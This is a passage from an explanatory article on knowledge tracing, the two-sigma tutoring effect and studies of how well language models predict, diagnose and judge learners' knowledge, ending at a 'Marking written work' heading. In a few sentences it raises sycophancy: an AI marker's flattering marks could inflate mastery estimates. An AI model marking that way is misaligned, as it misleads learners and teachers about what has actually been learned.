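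Standard knowledge tracing also does not model forgetting. As *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains, a learner who has mastered a skill in these models stays in that state indefinitely. If a pupil reaches 0.98 in September and does no fractions until March, the tutor still reports 0.98. Forgetting did not explain the overestimates on the Lisp tests, but students took those tests during the course. For its estimate to stay accurate months later, a tutor has to set another problem then or add a forgetting rate to its model.

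### Learners who never reach the threshold

Under the model, every practice has some chance of teaching the skill, so every learner should eventually master it, but some don't. Beck and Gong called this "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in mud. In a tutor that taught scatterplots, Beck and Rodrigo found that 63.2% of students who tried at least three problems had mastered the skill by the 15th, and barely more, 63.4%, by the 20th. Few students tried that many, so some of the others may have given up rather than been stuck.

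How common wheel-spinning is depends heavily on how researchers define it. In *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared two definitions on data from two algebra units and a geometry tutor. Beck and Gong's definition counts learners as stuck if they have not got three answers in a row right within their first ten tries. The other counts them as stuck if the model's prediction is below the level for mastery when one more answer, right or wrong, would hardly change it. In one algebra unit, the first definition flagged 6.6% of cases (one learner on one skill) and the second flagged 24.2%. The figures were 0.56% and 2.17% in the other algebra unit, and 10.2% and 13.2% in geometry. Even in geometry, where the definitions agreed most, both flagged only 42% of the cases that either one flagged.

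Wheel-spinning wastes time and can also end in false mastery. In the worked example, three right answers in a row are always enough to pass, however badly the learner did before. A learner who never acquires the skill and guesses right 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting such a run by luck over 20 problems. With the lenient marker, who credits half of this learner's answers, the chance is 79%. A tutor that keeps setting problems until the learner passes gives the learner many chances to pass by luck, and leniency makes each one much more likely to succeed. Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning* advises designers to prepare another kind of help for stuck learners instead of more problems of the same sort.

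### Deep knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four numbers with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data. The network processes a learner's answers in order and updates a long list of internal numbers after each one. It uses these numbers to predict whether the learner will get the next question right. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that such a network discovers the relations between skills automatically. If pupils who struggle with common denominators also tend to struggle with algebraic fractions, the network can use that pattern without an expert having to specify it.

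Deep knowledge tracing can predict learners' answers much better than Bayesian knowledge tracing. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on four datasets. On ASSISTments, which records American middle-school mathematics practice, Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.567 on the measure that Beck and Chang used, and deep knowledge tracing scored 0.750. The gap was smaller on data from a Korean test-preparation service, at 0.571 against 0.628. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) found that deep knowledge tracing correctly predicted 71.8% of answers on a British mathematics platform, more than any of the general-purpose language models tested. A baseline that ignored the individual learner predicted 66.5%, which suggests that there is still much room for improvement.

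A tutor also needs to know whether the learner has the skill, which Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates, while deep knowledge tracing estimates whether the next answer will be right. In the worked example, a learner who certainly has the skill has a 0.90 chance of getting the next answer right, so a threshold of 0.95 on that chance would never pass anyone. Meng and colleagues show that this difference matters in practice. On ASSISTments, a threshold of 0.80 passed learners in 89% of cases under the Bayesian model and in 11% under the deep one. The Bayesian model passed them after an average of only 1.4 attempts, which is very little evidence of mastery. Raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed learners' success on their next few problems by half a percentage point at most.

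A teacher can redo a Bayesian model's calculation by hand, as in the worked example, and see which answers or assumed rates led to its judgment. This isn't possible with a neural network, because none of its internal numbers stands for a particular skill. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite criticism of deep knowledge tracing for this, and for making inconsistent predictions about learners in similar states of knowledge. A teacher who doubts a network's judgment has little to examine except the learner's answers.

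*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowledge tracing models also often fail to predict wrong answers, the error that leads to false judgments of mastery. Most of these models don't indicate how reliable a particular prediction is. The researchers address this by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much each prediction varies. When they set aside the 20% of predictions that varied most, to pass to a teacher, accuracy on the rest was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than accuracy overall. They have not yet tested this in a classroom, so it is unclear whether teachers would judge the difficult cases any better.

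### The advantages of a fixed rule

Despite their faults, these systems give a numerical estimate and use an explicit criterion for mastery. Corbett and colleagues' tutor predicted that students would score 94% on a test, but they scored 88%. The researchers could therefore measure how much the tutor had overestimated the students, then look for the cause and correct it. A tutor that tells a learner "Great, you've got it!" hasn't made a prediction precise enough to check this way.

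The calculation also takes no account of what the learner would like to hear, and it isn't trained on learners' approval. Knowledge tracing uses nothing from the lesson except whether each answer was right, so the estimate would fall just as far for a learner who hands in 5/12 and mentions a test tomorrow as for one who hands it in and says nothing. The programming tutor marked answers against fixed rules, but if a language model does the marking, any sycophancy in its marks will still affect the estimate.

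A fixed rule can also keep the judgment of mastery separate from the decision about what to do next. In the high school version of the Carnegie Mellon tutors, pupils had only 25 to 45 hours a year at the computer, so the designers capped the number of problems in each section. Pupils who mastered every skill "graduated" from the section, and those who reached the cap first were "promoted" to the next one. At one Pittsburgh school, an average of 18% of pupils graduated from each section. The tutor moved the other 82% on without recording them as having mastered the material.

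## Why has the two-sigma effect shrunk?

Benny's school made pupils pass a test before they moved on, almost twenty years before Corbett and Anderson wrote a similar rule into their software. Teachers call this mastery learning, and one of its main advocates was Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, enough to put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of pupils in ordinary classes. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked nearly as well.

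Developers of tutoring software adopted the figure as a goal. Von Hippel (2024) reports in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* that in 2001 Corbett described computer tutors as "solving the two sigma problem", and that in 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted an AI tutor in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

Reviews now put the typical effect of tutoring at about a third of a standard deviation, and lower in large programmes. The later studies mostly examined other kinds of tutoring, used broader tests and, in some cases, covered thousands of pupils, so the smaller effect does not mean that tutors have got worse.

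### The experiments behind the claim

Bloom's table of teaching methods had tutoring at the top, with an effect size of 2.00. Von Hippel traces that figure to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Bloom said he had adapted the table from a paper by Herb Walberg, but Walberg's figure for tutoring was 0.40. Bloom kept the 0.40 lower in the table but relabelled it as the effect of "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring". He drew his well-known graph of the two-sigma effect by hand as an illustration and did not fit it to data.

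Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to ordinary lessons, to mastery learning in a class, or to tutoring. The fourth and fifth graders studied probability and the eighth graders studied cartography, because these topics were new to them. After three weeks, all the pupils took a test on that material. Tutored pupils scored on average two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary lessons.

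In a passage from a 2011 review, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, VanLehn points out that each tutor taught three pupils at a time in five of the six experiments Bloom drew on. The sixth experiment, which was one-to-one, had an effect of 1.95, so sharing a tutor apparently made little difference to the pupils' results. The tutors were ordinary undergraduates studying education, with a week's training.

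Von Hippel read both dissertations expecting weak work, but found small, well-designed experiments. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the tutored pupils were more able to begin with. The difference in scores was probably real, but tutoring was only one of its causes.

### How much of it was tutoring?

All the pupils took a quiz at the end of each unit. A tutored pupil who scored below the pass mark reviewed the missed ideas with the tutor and then took a new quiz. Von Hippel gives the pass mark as 80% in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's. Pupils in ordinary lessons had no second quiz. Although Bloom thought that tutored pupils needed very little of this correction, those in Anania's experiment scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 points higher in week three. Luck may explain part of the rise, because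 pupils took a retest only after a low score, and people tend to do better after an unlucky result.

Pupils in the mastery-learning classes, who had quizzes and corrections but no tutor, scored about 1.1 standard deviations above those in ordinary lessons. Von Hippel subtracts this from the full two-sigma effect and credits the remaining 0.9 to tutoring. Others divide the effect similarly. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, calculate 1.06 for mastery learning and 0.85 for tutoring, while Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, put them at 1.2 and 0.8.

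This subtraction assumes that a tutor adds the same amount with or without the quizzes. Anania and Burke couldn't test this, because they had no group that was tutored without quizzes. Tutoring alone would have produced more than 0.9 if tutors would have found and corrected the same mistakes without the quizzes, and less if they relied on the quizzes to learn what needed correcting. The second possibility is more plausible, because tutors in the circulation experiments overlooked most of their learners' misconceptions.

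The 0.9 also includes several advantages besides individual attention. Anania and Burke's tutors were trained to give clues, summarise often, ask leading questions and handle corrections, while the class teachers were not. The training may not have mattered much, since Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which trained tutors had an effect of 0.41 and untrained ones 0.36. But Anania and Burke's tutors may have had better training than usual. Burke estimated that tutored pupils also got about an hour more teaching a week. The tutoring also replaced their class lessons on the topic. In the same Education Next article, von Hippel cites a 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, who found tutoring about 50% more effective when it replaced class than when it was added to it.

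Another explanation, from VanLehn, is that the tutors held pupils to a higher standard. By his account, tutored pupils had to reach 90% on the quizzes and mastery classes only 80%, and this alone could explain why tutoring did better. His account of Anania's pass mark conflicts with von Hippel's. Even if VanLehn is right about the pass mark, ten percentage points probably made little difference. Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which raising the criterion from 80% to 90% had virtually no effect. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a review of this research, describes a 1990 meta-analysis in which the largest improvement came when courses demanded more than 90%.

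### Later studies tested other kinds of tutoring

Two years before Bloom's essay, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reviewed 65 tutoring studies. Von Hippel gives their average effect as 0.33, though Kulik and Fletcher give it as 0.40. Only one of the studies, with 32 students, found a two-sigma effect. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised studies and found an average effect of 0.37. None of those studies found a two-sigma effect. More recent summaries report smaller effects. A handbook chapter on tutoring for AEFP, an American association for education finance and policy, gives an average of about 0.29, as does AIBM, a research institute. AIBM adds that the effect falls from 0.41 in pre-kindergarten and kindergarten to 0.13 in grades 6 to 11, mostly because literacy tutoring helps older pupils less.

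Von Hippel reports that nobody has replicated the experiment behind Bloom's result, so these studies are not failed replications. To repeat it as closely as possible, researchers would have to replace class with trained tutors for three weeks, teach an unfamiliar topic, and correct and retest every pupil who fell short. Most tutoring is added to class instead of replacing it, and many of the studies in the 1982 review used other pupils as tutors. The lower averages don't show that Anania and Burke were wrong, though they are a better guide to what an ordinary programme will achieve.

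Two-sigma effects have also appeared elsewhere. Kulik and Fletcher describe two evaluations of the Digital Tutor, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, developed to train Navy information-systems technicians. Its students studied for 8 weeks in one evaluation and 16 in the other, and the researchers compared them with students in classroom courses about twice as long. The effect sizes were 1.97 and 3.18. The tests included a four-hour written paper and an oral examination by a review board, so these students could do more than answer familiar quiz questions. But the two evaluations had only 64 participants combined, and no other result among the 50 that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed was nearly as large.

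### Narrow tests and broad tests

Anania and Burke tested pupils only on what the pupils had just spent three weeks learning. A test like this can show a large gain that a broader one would barely detect. Suppose a 50-question mathematics test includes five questions on adding fractions. Untutored pupils get two of the five right on average, with a standard deviation of one question, and tutored pupils get four right. On those five questions, the effect size is 2. If scores on the whole test have a standard deviation of eight questions, the effect size for the same two-question gain is only 0.25.

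Researchers have found a similar pattern in three bodies of work:

| Kind of teaching | Effect on tests made for the study or course | Effect on standardised tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | 0.84 | 0.27 | Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, in von Hippel |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 0.73 | 0.13 | Kulik and Fletcher |
| Mastery learning | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1990 meta-analysis, in Nintil |

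The type of test is the explanation for the smaller effects with the most evidence behind it. Kulik and Fletcher recorded 15 features of each evaluation, and the type of test was most closely related to the result. Among evaluations that used the same type of test, none of the other features made a significant difference. However, only nine evaluations relied entirely on standardised tests, so they could have missed a modest influence from another feature. Comparisons within a single study are more persuasive, because the teaching is the same. In a 1997 evaluation of an algebra tutor that later became Cognitive Tutor, the effect was 0.99 on problem-solving tests written for the evaluation and 0.36 on standardised tests.

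A small effect on a broad test may understate what pupils learned. The algebra tutor taught problem solving, which the standardised multiple-choice tests did not emphasise. A judgement of mastery also concerns a narrow skill. To check whether a learner can add fractions, a teacher needs a good set of fraction problems rather than a general mathematics test.

Tests made for a study are often both narrow and written by people who want the teaching to succeed, and the averages in the table can't separate these two influences. Kulik and Fletcher did exclude evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons. A narrow test can still be independent. A third party developed the Digital Tutor's tests, which covered the work of a Navy technician. Olney and colleagues took similar care in a nine-week trial of Guru, a computer tutor for biology, with 34 tenth graders. The researcher who wrote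 the test questions had no access to Guru's lectures and did not know which topics each student would study with a tutor.

The effects in that trial also depended on when students were tested. Compared with classroom teaching alone, Guru had an effect of 0.71 and human tutors 0.66 on tests straight after the sessions. On tests one to two weeks later, the effects were 0.36 and 0.39. The study was small, but a tutor who judged these students at the end of a session would have overestimated how far ahead they would be a week or two later.

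Researchers can also inflate an average by choosing which results to include. In 1997, the developers of Cognitive Tutor reported that its early versions had raised scores by an average of one standard deviation. Kulik and Fletcher show that, from one study, the developers included the gain of 0.99 standard deviations on their own tests but left out the 0.36 on standardised tests. From another, they included the results of a teacher who had used the software before, whose pupils gained 0.96, but left out those of two teachers new to it, whose pupils did 0.23 worse than pupils without it. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse later reviewed six evaluations of the algebra course that met its standards, some only with reservations, and found an average effect close to zero.

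### Small trials and large programmes

Larger programmes tend to have smaller effects, even when the test does not change. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42. The effect was 0.55 in programmes that offered tutoring to fewer than 100 pupils, 0.32 for 100 to 399 pupils, 0.25 for 400 to 999, and 0.14 for 1,000 or more. When they counted only American programmes and standardised tests, the effects for the two largest programme sizes were 0.21 and 0.16. Only nine of the trials covered programmes with at least 1,000 pupils, so the figures for that group are imprecise.

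Part of this decline could come from the way researchers publish and calculate results. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the published ones will overstate the effect. Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. Results did not cluster just inside the threshold for statistical significance, and there was no obvious shortage of small studies with weak results. But studies in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45, compared with 0.22 for other reports. This gap is hard to interpret because the other reports tended to be newer, and newer studies generally find smaller effects.

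The choice of standard deviation may matter too. Most programmes select struggling pupils, whose scores vary less than those of pupils in general. Suppose tutoring adds 3 marks on a test with a national standard deviation of 15, but the selected pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 9. Dividing by 9 gives an effect of 0.33, while dividing by 15 gives 0.20. If small programmes choose more similar pupils than large ones, their effects will look larger even when the pupils gain the same number of marks. Kraft and colleagues consider this likely but could not measure how much it contributes.

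Larger programmes also offer different tutoring and serve different pupils. Those with 400 or more pupils were about 10 percentage points less likely to provide one-to-one tutoring. Programmes with 100 to 399 pupils planned an average of 39 hours of tutoring, compared with 27 for those with more than 1,000. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for differences in design, subject, age group and type of test, the link between size and effect weakened by only about 30%. Smaller programmes served more pupils who had special educational needs or were still learning English, so they may have reached more of the children with the most to gain.

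Good design seems to prevent some of the decline. Kraft and colleagues looked separately at programmes that taught in person during the school day, with no more than three pupils to a tutor, at least three sessions a week, at least 15 hours in total and a set curriculum. In this group, the effect was 18% smaller in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils than in the smallest programmes, compared with 42% smaller across all programmes. Schools that run programmes with all these features may be better run in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the features caused the difference.

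### Hours planned and hours received

Kraft and colleagues found no steady relationship between total hours of tutoring and results. One reason may be that they had to use the hours each programme planned, because few trials recorded the hours pupils received. They also measured the effect of offering tutoring, whether or not pupils turned up. If tutoring raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations among pupils who attend, and only half attend, the average effect of the offer is 0.15. Non-attendance was hardly a problem for Anania and Burke, because tutoring replaced their pupils' regular lessons.

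Two programmes in Chicago show how much the effect of tutoring can depend on how it is delivered. Von Hippel describes an evaluation of private tutoring that four American school districts bought for disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012. Pupils averaged half an hour a week with a tutor, often in a group. Scores rose only in Chicago, by just 0.06 standard deviations. Some of the city's high schools later used Saga Education, whose tutors taught two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day and ended each session with a short quiz. It raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. Saga's tutors also had 100 hours of training, so the extra tutoring time was not the only difference.

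Since the pandemic, governments and school districts have tried tutoring on a much larger scale, with mostly small gains. Kraft and colleagues summarise evaluations that compared tutored pupils with similar untutored ones, without random assignment. Across eight American districts in 2022–23, where more than 12,000 pupils received tutoring or small-group teaching, the average effects were 0.03 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading, neither statistically significant. In Nashville, where attendance was good and the district's own teachers did the tutoring, reading improved by 0.09 but mathematics did not improve. England's National Tutoring Programme had effects of 0.06 in mathematics and 0.03 in English at primary level, and no effect among pupils aged 14 to 16. A programme across the Australian state of Victoria had no significant effect.

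Low attendance is probably part of the reason. *The Dosage Dilemma*, a 2026 study of three ways to deliver tutoring in school, notes that programmes rarely get the participation they want. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) describes a study of several districts. The largest gain, about three and a half months of learning, was in a New Mexico district where pupils received more than 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) of tutoring a year. This is consistent with hours mattering, but a district that can deliver so many probably has other strengths too.

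### Feedback and repeated checking

Software can be nearly as effective as human tutors, which suggests that individual attention from a person was not the main reason for Bloom's result. *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) compared the two using studies of adults and computers teaching the same kinds of problems. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors had an average effect of 0.79, software that gives feedback on each step of a solution had 0.76, and software that checks only the final answer had 0.31. For the sum 1/2 + 1/3, step-by-step software would respond when the learner wrote 3/6 + 2/6, while answer-checking software would wait for the final answer. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors beat step-by-step software by 0.21 on average, but only three of the differences were statistically significant.

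The ten studies behind the 0.79 include Anania's one-to-one experiment, and Kulik and Fletcher put the figure at 0.68 without it. They also suggest caution about VanLehn's lower figure of 0.40 for software that discusses the reasoning behind each step. In some studies of such software, the comparison group read text taken from the software's own explanations, so it received much of the same teaching. Compared with ordinary teaching, this kind of software had an effect of 0.63, almost the same as the 0.60 for the other kind. A review of college studies that Kulik and Fletcher cite also found that the effect depended on the comparison group. Tutoring software had an effect of 0.86 compared with no teaching and 0.37 compared with ordinary teaching, and students who used it did 0.25 standard deviations worse than those with human tutors.

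VanLehn also reviewed about twenty studies of why human tutoring works. He found strong evidence for hints and feedback, which software can provide too, but only weak evidence for detailed diagnosis of the learner or sophisticated teaching strategies. In later work, he describes an experiment in which tutoring became more effective when researchers told tutors which correct ideas their pupils had not yet mastered. A quiz at the end of each unit gives a tutor similar information, which may be why Anania and Burke's tutors did so well without being experts.

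Repeated checking therefore probably accounts for a large part of the original two sigmas, and the best estimate of that part is the 1.1 sigmas from mastery learning. But that estimate comes from tests of the same material as the quizzes. On standardised tests, as the table shows, mastery learning has had almost no measurable effect, and Robert Slavin found effects close to zero when he reviewed what he considered the better studies in 1987. Pupils who are checked on a skill until they pass will usually learn that skill, but they may need other teaching to learn more than that.

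The checks also limited how much a tutor's kindness could affect a pupil's progress. Anania and Burke's tutors learned to be "appropriately generous with praise" whenever a pupil improved, but a pupil who scored 70% on a quiz still had to review the mistakes and take another quiz.

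## Can language models tell what a learner knows?

Anania and Burke's tutors relied on a quiz to determine whether a pupil had understood a unit, but an LLM tutor often has only the conversation to go on. Researchers have tested how well language models judge learners by giving the models records of past work, with no learner present to please. In these tests, models predict a learner's next answer, explain a wrong answer, or mark written work. The published results are weakest for prediction and strongest for marking, though the prediction tests also used the weakest models.

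### Predicting the next answer

A language model can attempt knowledge tracing if the prompt lists a learner's earlier answers. In the British comparison mentioned earlier, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave language models the text of each question a pupil had answered, the skill it tested and whether the pupil had been right. They then asked for a yes or no on whether the pupil would get the next question right. GPT-4o-mini predicted 58.6% of answers correctly, Qwen 2.5 7B 64.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, compared with 72% to 73% for the specialised models. Gemini, the best of the three, only matched the baseline that ignored the individual pupil.

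A much smaller model, Llama 1B, scored 33.5% at first, largely because it often failed to reply in the required format. After training on other pupils' answers, it scored 71.0%, close to the specialised models. General-purpose models may therefore do badly at this task mainly because their training data contains few records of how real pupils answer a series of questions.

*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could predict if a pupil would answer a problem correctly. Each model made about 27,000 predictions, covering 500 American pupils. The prompts included what each pupil had written and whether the pupil had used hints. The answers were chosen to have nearly equal numbers of right and wrong, so predicting success every time would have scored 51.3%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored 56.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.3%.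 Lengthening a pupil's record from 50 problems to 400 made almost no difference.

Most of the models were much better at predicting right answers than wrong ones:

| Model | Right answers predicted | Wrong answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning version | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, standard version | 56.5% | 51.0% |

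By these figures, Llama predicted success before 85% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones, so its predictions gave almost no information about the pupil. A tutor that relied on them would miss most of the pupils who were about to fail. (The data count an answer as wrong if the pupil asked for a hint, so some of these pupils did eventually find the right answer.) Worden and colleagues call this an optimism bias and suggest that it comes from training on correct reasoning. It resembles the error of the human tutors who privately assumed that learners understood the circulation correctly. There was nobody to flatter in either case, although training on approval could conceivably make a model more positive in general.

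The models could predict common mistakes to some extent. On multiple-choice questions, the best model picked the most popular wrong option 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance. One example from Worden and colleagues is 1/2 + 1/3, where 2/5 attracts pupils and 1/5 has no obvious reasoning behind it. Predicting an individual pupil's mistake was much harder. When a pupil gave a wrong answer, the models had predicted that answer only 4% to 14% of the time.

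The models were also poor at recognising which questions would be informative. Given two problems, they had to choose the one that better separated strong pupils from weak ones. All four did worse than chance, scoring from 31% to 47%. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treated the harder problem as the more informative one, but a problem that almost everyone gets wrong does little to separate strong pupils from weak ones. An LLM tutor that chooses its own questions could therefore end up judging learners on weak evidence.

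### Estimates that move the wrong way

A tutor also has to revise its estimate sensibly as answers come in. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared deep knowledge tracing, which uses a specialised neural network, with Llama 3 8B on records from ASSISTments, the source of Worden and colleagues' data. On Beck and Chang's measure of how well a model ranks answers, where guesswork scores 0.5, deep knowledge tracing scored 0.83 and Llama scored 0.69. Training Llama on pupils' records raised its score to 0.77 but took 198 hours on powerful hardware, while the specialised network trained in under a minute.

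The researchers then checked whether each estimate rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. Llama's estimates moved the wrong way 50% of the time before training, as random movement would, and 45% of the time after it. Deep knowledge tracing did better but still moved the wrong way 41% of the time, so Hooshyar and colleagues are generous when they describe its updates as directionally correct. Some of these movements may have been reasonable, since a pupil could have done badly on a related skill between two attempts. Bayesian knowledge tracing avoids part of the problem by design, because a right answer can never lower the estimate as long as people with a skill are more likely to answer correctly than people without it.

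This comparison put Llama at a disadvantage because its prompt identified each question only by a number and the name of a skill, such as "Addition and Subtraction Integers". Without the wording of the questions, Llama could make little use of a language model's main advantage, its ability to read.

### What a model can learn from the conversation

Language models do better than conventional knowledge tracing when the evidence is a conversation. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on transcripts of tutoring to predict whether the pupil's next reply would be right. The model makes two estimates before each reply. It estimates the pupil's ability by comparing how strongly it favours the word "good" over "bad" as a description of the pupil, and it estimates the difficulty of the tutor's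 next question by comparing "hard" with "easy". A standard formula from educational testing then combines them:

probability of a right reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a*, which the system learns from data, controls how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the probability of a correct answer. If *a* is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the probability is 73%. If the tutor then asks a question whose difficulty exceeds ability by 1, the probability drops to 27%, even though the pupil's estimated ability has not changed. A wrong answer to a hard question therefore does not necessarily mean that the pupil has forgotten anything.

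On real conversations from the British platform, this system scored 0.65 on the same measure of ranking, and the best conventional model scored 0.56. The gap was wider, at 0.77 against 0.63, on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the pupil, but simulated pupils may be easier to predict. The conventional models were given only the skills involved and whether each reply was right, and they were trained on fewer than 1,600 real conversations, far less data than they normally use. Even so, the result suggests that what pupils say contains useful evidence missing from a list of right and wrong answers. An earlier language-model system without the separate estimate of difficulty did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from reading the conversation.

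All the models in these prediction tests were small or are now old, so the results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Reasoning made only a modest difference in Worden and colleagues' test, where the reasoning version of Qwen scored 55.8% and the standard version 54.0%. Training on learners' records helped much more in the other studies.

### Working out why an answer is wrong

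Noticing a mistake and working out its cause appear to be separate abilities. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Mistral 7B was the best at judging whether a pupil's reply contained a mistake when tested on both right and wrong replies, but the worst at naming the misconception behind an error. Qwen3.5 9B was the best at naming misconceptions, choosing the correct one from a list of 55 in 54.5% of cases.

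Showing these models the whole conversation, rather than only the pupil's latest reply, raised the share of replies they judged to be wrong from 56% to 80%, on average. Only a quarter of the replies were wrong. The extra context did not help the models tell right replies from wrong ones, since with it they rejected both about as often. On a test made up entirely of mistakes, rejecting more replies raises the score, and the models' scores did rise on two such tests.

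Diagnosis gets harder as the list of possible misconceptions grows. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) uses 922 real conversations in which a human tutor had identified the pupil's misconception, with 546 different descriptions in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when it had to choose from the whole list at once, and simple keyword matching put the right description first more often. Results improved when a model first wrote its own description of the misconception, a search program found the most similar entries on the list, and a model then ranked those. After some extra training, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B did better overall with this method than Claude did.

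An example from this study shows why exact diagnosis can be difficult for anyone. A pupil chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor recorded that the pupil confused squaring with doubling, while the system's first choice was that the pupil multiplied the number by its exponent. Both rules give 14, so the answer alone couldn't show which one the pupil used. Asking for 7³ might have shown this, because a pupil who doubles would say 14 and one who multiplies by the exponent would say 21. Instead, the tutor led the pupil to 49, asked "is this ok?", and said goodbye after the pupil replied "ok".

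### When models agree with each other

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested more recent models on 100 segments of online mathematics lessons taught by human tutors. In each segment a pupil had gone wrong, and the task was to decide how. The researchers used five types of failure and a sixth label for cases where the transcript did not contain enough evidence. After discussing their disagreements, two researchers settled on these labels:

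| Label | Meaning | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual gap | The pupil has a wrong mathematical idea | 45 |
| Not applicable | There is too little evidence for a diagnosis | 21 |
| Uncertainty | The pupil doesn't know, or reports a technical problem | 14 |
| Misattribution | The pupil uses numbers or context from another problem | 8 |
| Operator selection | The pupil chooses the wrong operation | 6 |
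| Procedural slip | The pupil uses the right method but makes an error | 6 |

A learner who solves 1/2 + 1/3 by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, to get 2/5, has a conceptual gap. One who correctly writes 3/6 + 2/6 but miscounts and gets 4/6 has made a procedural slip. The researchers deliberately included many segments of the kinds hardest to tell apart, so the numbers do not measure how common each failure is.

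Before their discussion, the two researchers had agreed on 71 segments. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers' kappa of 0.588 implies that they would have agreed on about 30 segments by chance, so they achieved 41 of the 70 agreements possible beyond chance.

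Cohn and colleagues gave the same segments to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the full labelling instructions and 17 worked examples. The models agreed less with the final human labels (kappas of 0.524, 0.559 and 0.597) than with each other (0.755 to 0.781). A majority vote among the three had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, below the best single model's. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a stronger model set to reason for as long as possible, reached only 0.594.

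The models agreed with the final labels about as well as the two researchers first agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that a model is as good as a trained person. The comparison favours the models. The researchers first agreed with each other on 71 segments, and if every dispute ended with one of their two labels, they matched the final labels on about 85 on average. Because the researchers also wrote the final labels, a fairer test would compare the models with a third trained person. The sample is also small, so the plausible range for Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa is wide, from 0.46 to 0.71.

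The stronger evidence against the models is that they all made the same kinds of mistake. Whenever the right label was not a conceptual gap, their most common error was to diagnose one. They did this for 61% of procedural slips, though there were only six such segments. They also labelled the evidence insufficient in only 9% to 10% of segments, compared with 21% for the researchers. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap in one segment where a pupil correctly worked out two steps of a division before the recording became too unclear to make out the final answer.

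If a developer used one of these models to check another, the second would often confirm the first one's mistake because it makes the same one. The mistakes also underestimate what the learner knows, so flattery cannot explain them. A tutor acting on such a diagnosis would reteach something the learner already understood, and would be more likely to miss real understanding than to see understanding that isn't there. Cohn and colleagues interviewed teachers and tutors, one of whom worried that pupils corrected in this way for mere slips would come to believe they were bad at maths.

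Models expect too much success when predicting answers but find too many deep misunderstandings when explaining mistakes, perhaps because a model with little to go on falls back on the most usual answer for the task. Cohn and colleagues' test could not show whether models make the opposite error, missing a faulty idea behind right answers, because every segment came from an objective that the pupil had not completed. A model that did well on the test might still have wrongly judged that Benny understood. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the transcripts did not include the screen on which the tutor and pupil were working.

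A correct diagnosis is useful only if the tutor acts on it. Lee and colleagues told their tutoring models either a simulated pupil's actual misconception or a deliberately wrong one, then gave the pupil a new problem after the lesson. The pupil's success rate was nearly the same either way. Real pupils might react differently, but the finding suggests that these tutors gave much the same lesson whatever the diagnosis.

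### Marking written work

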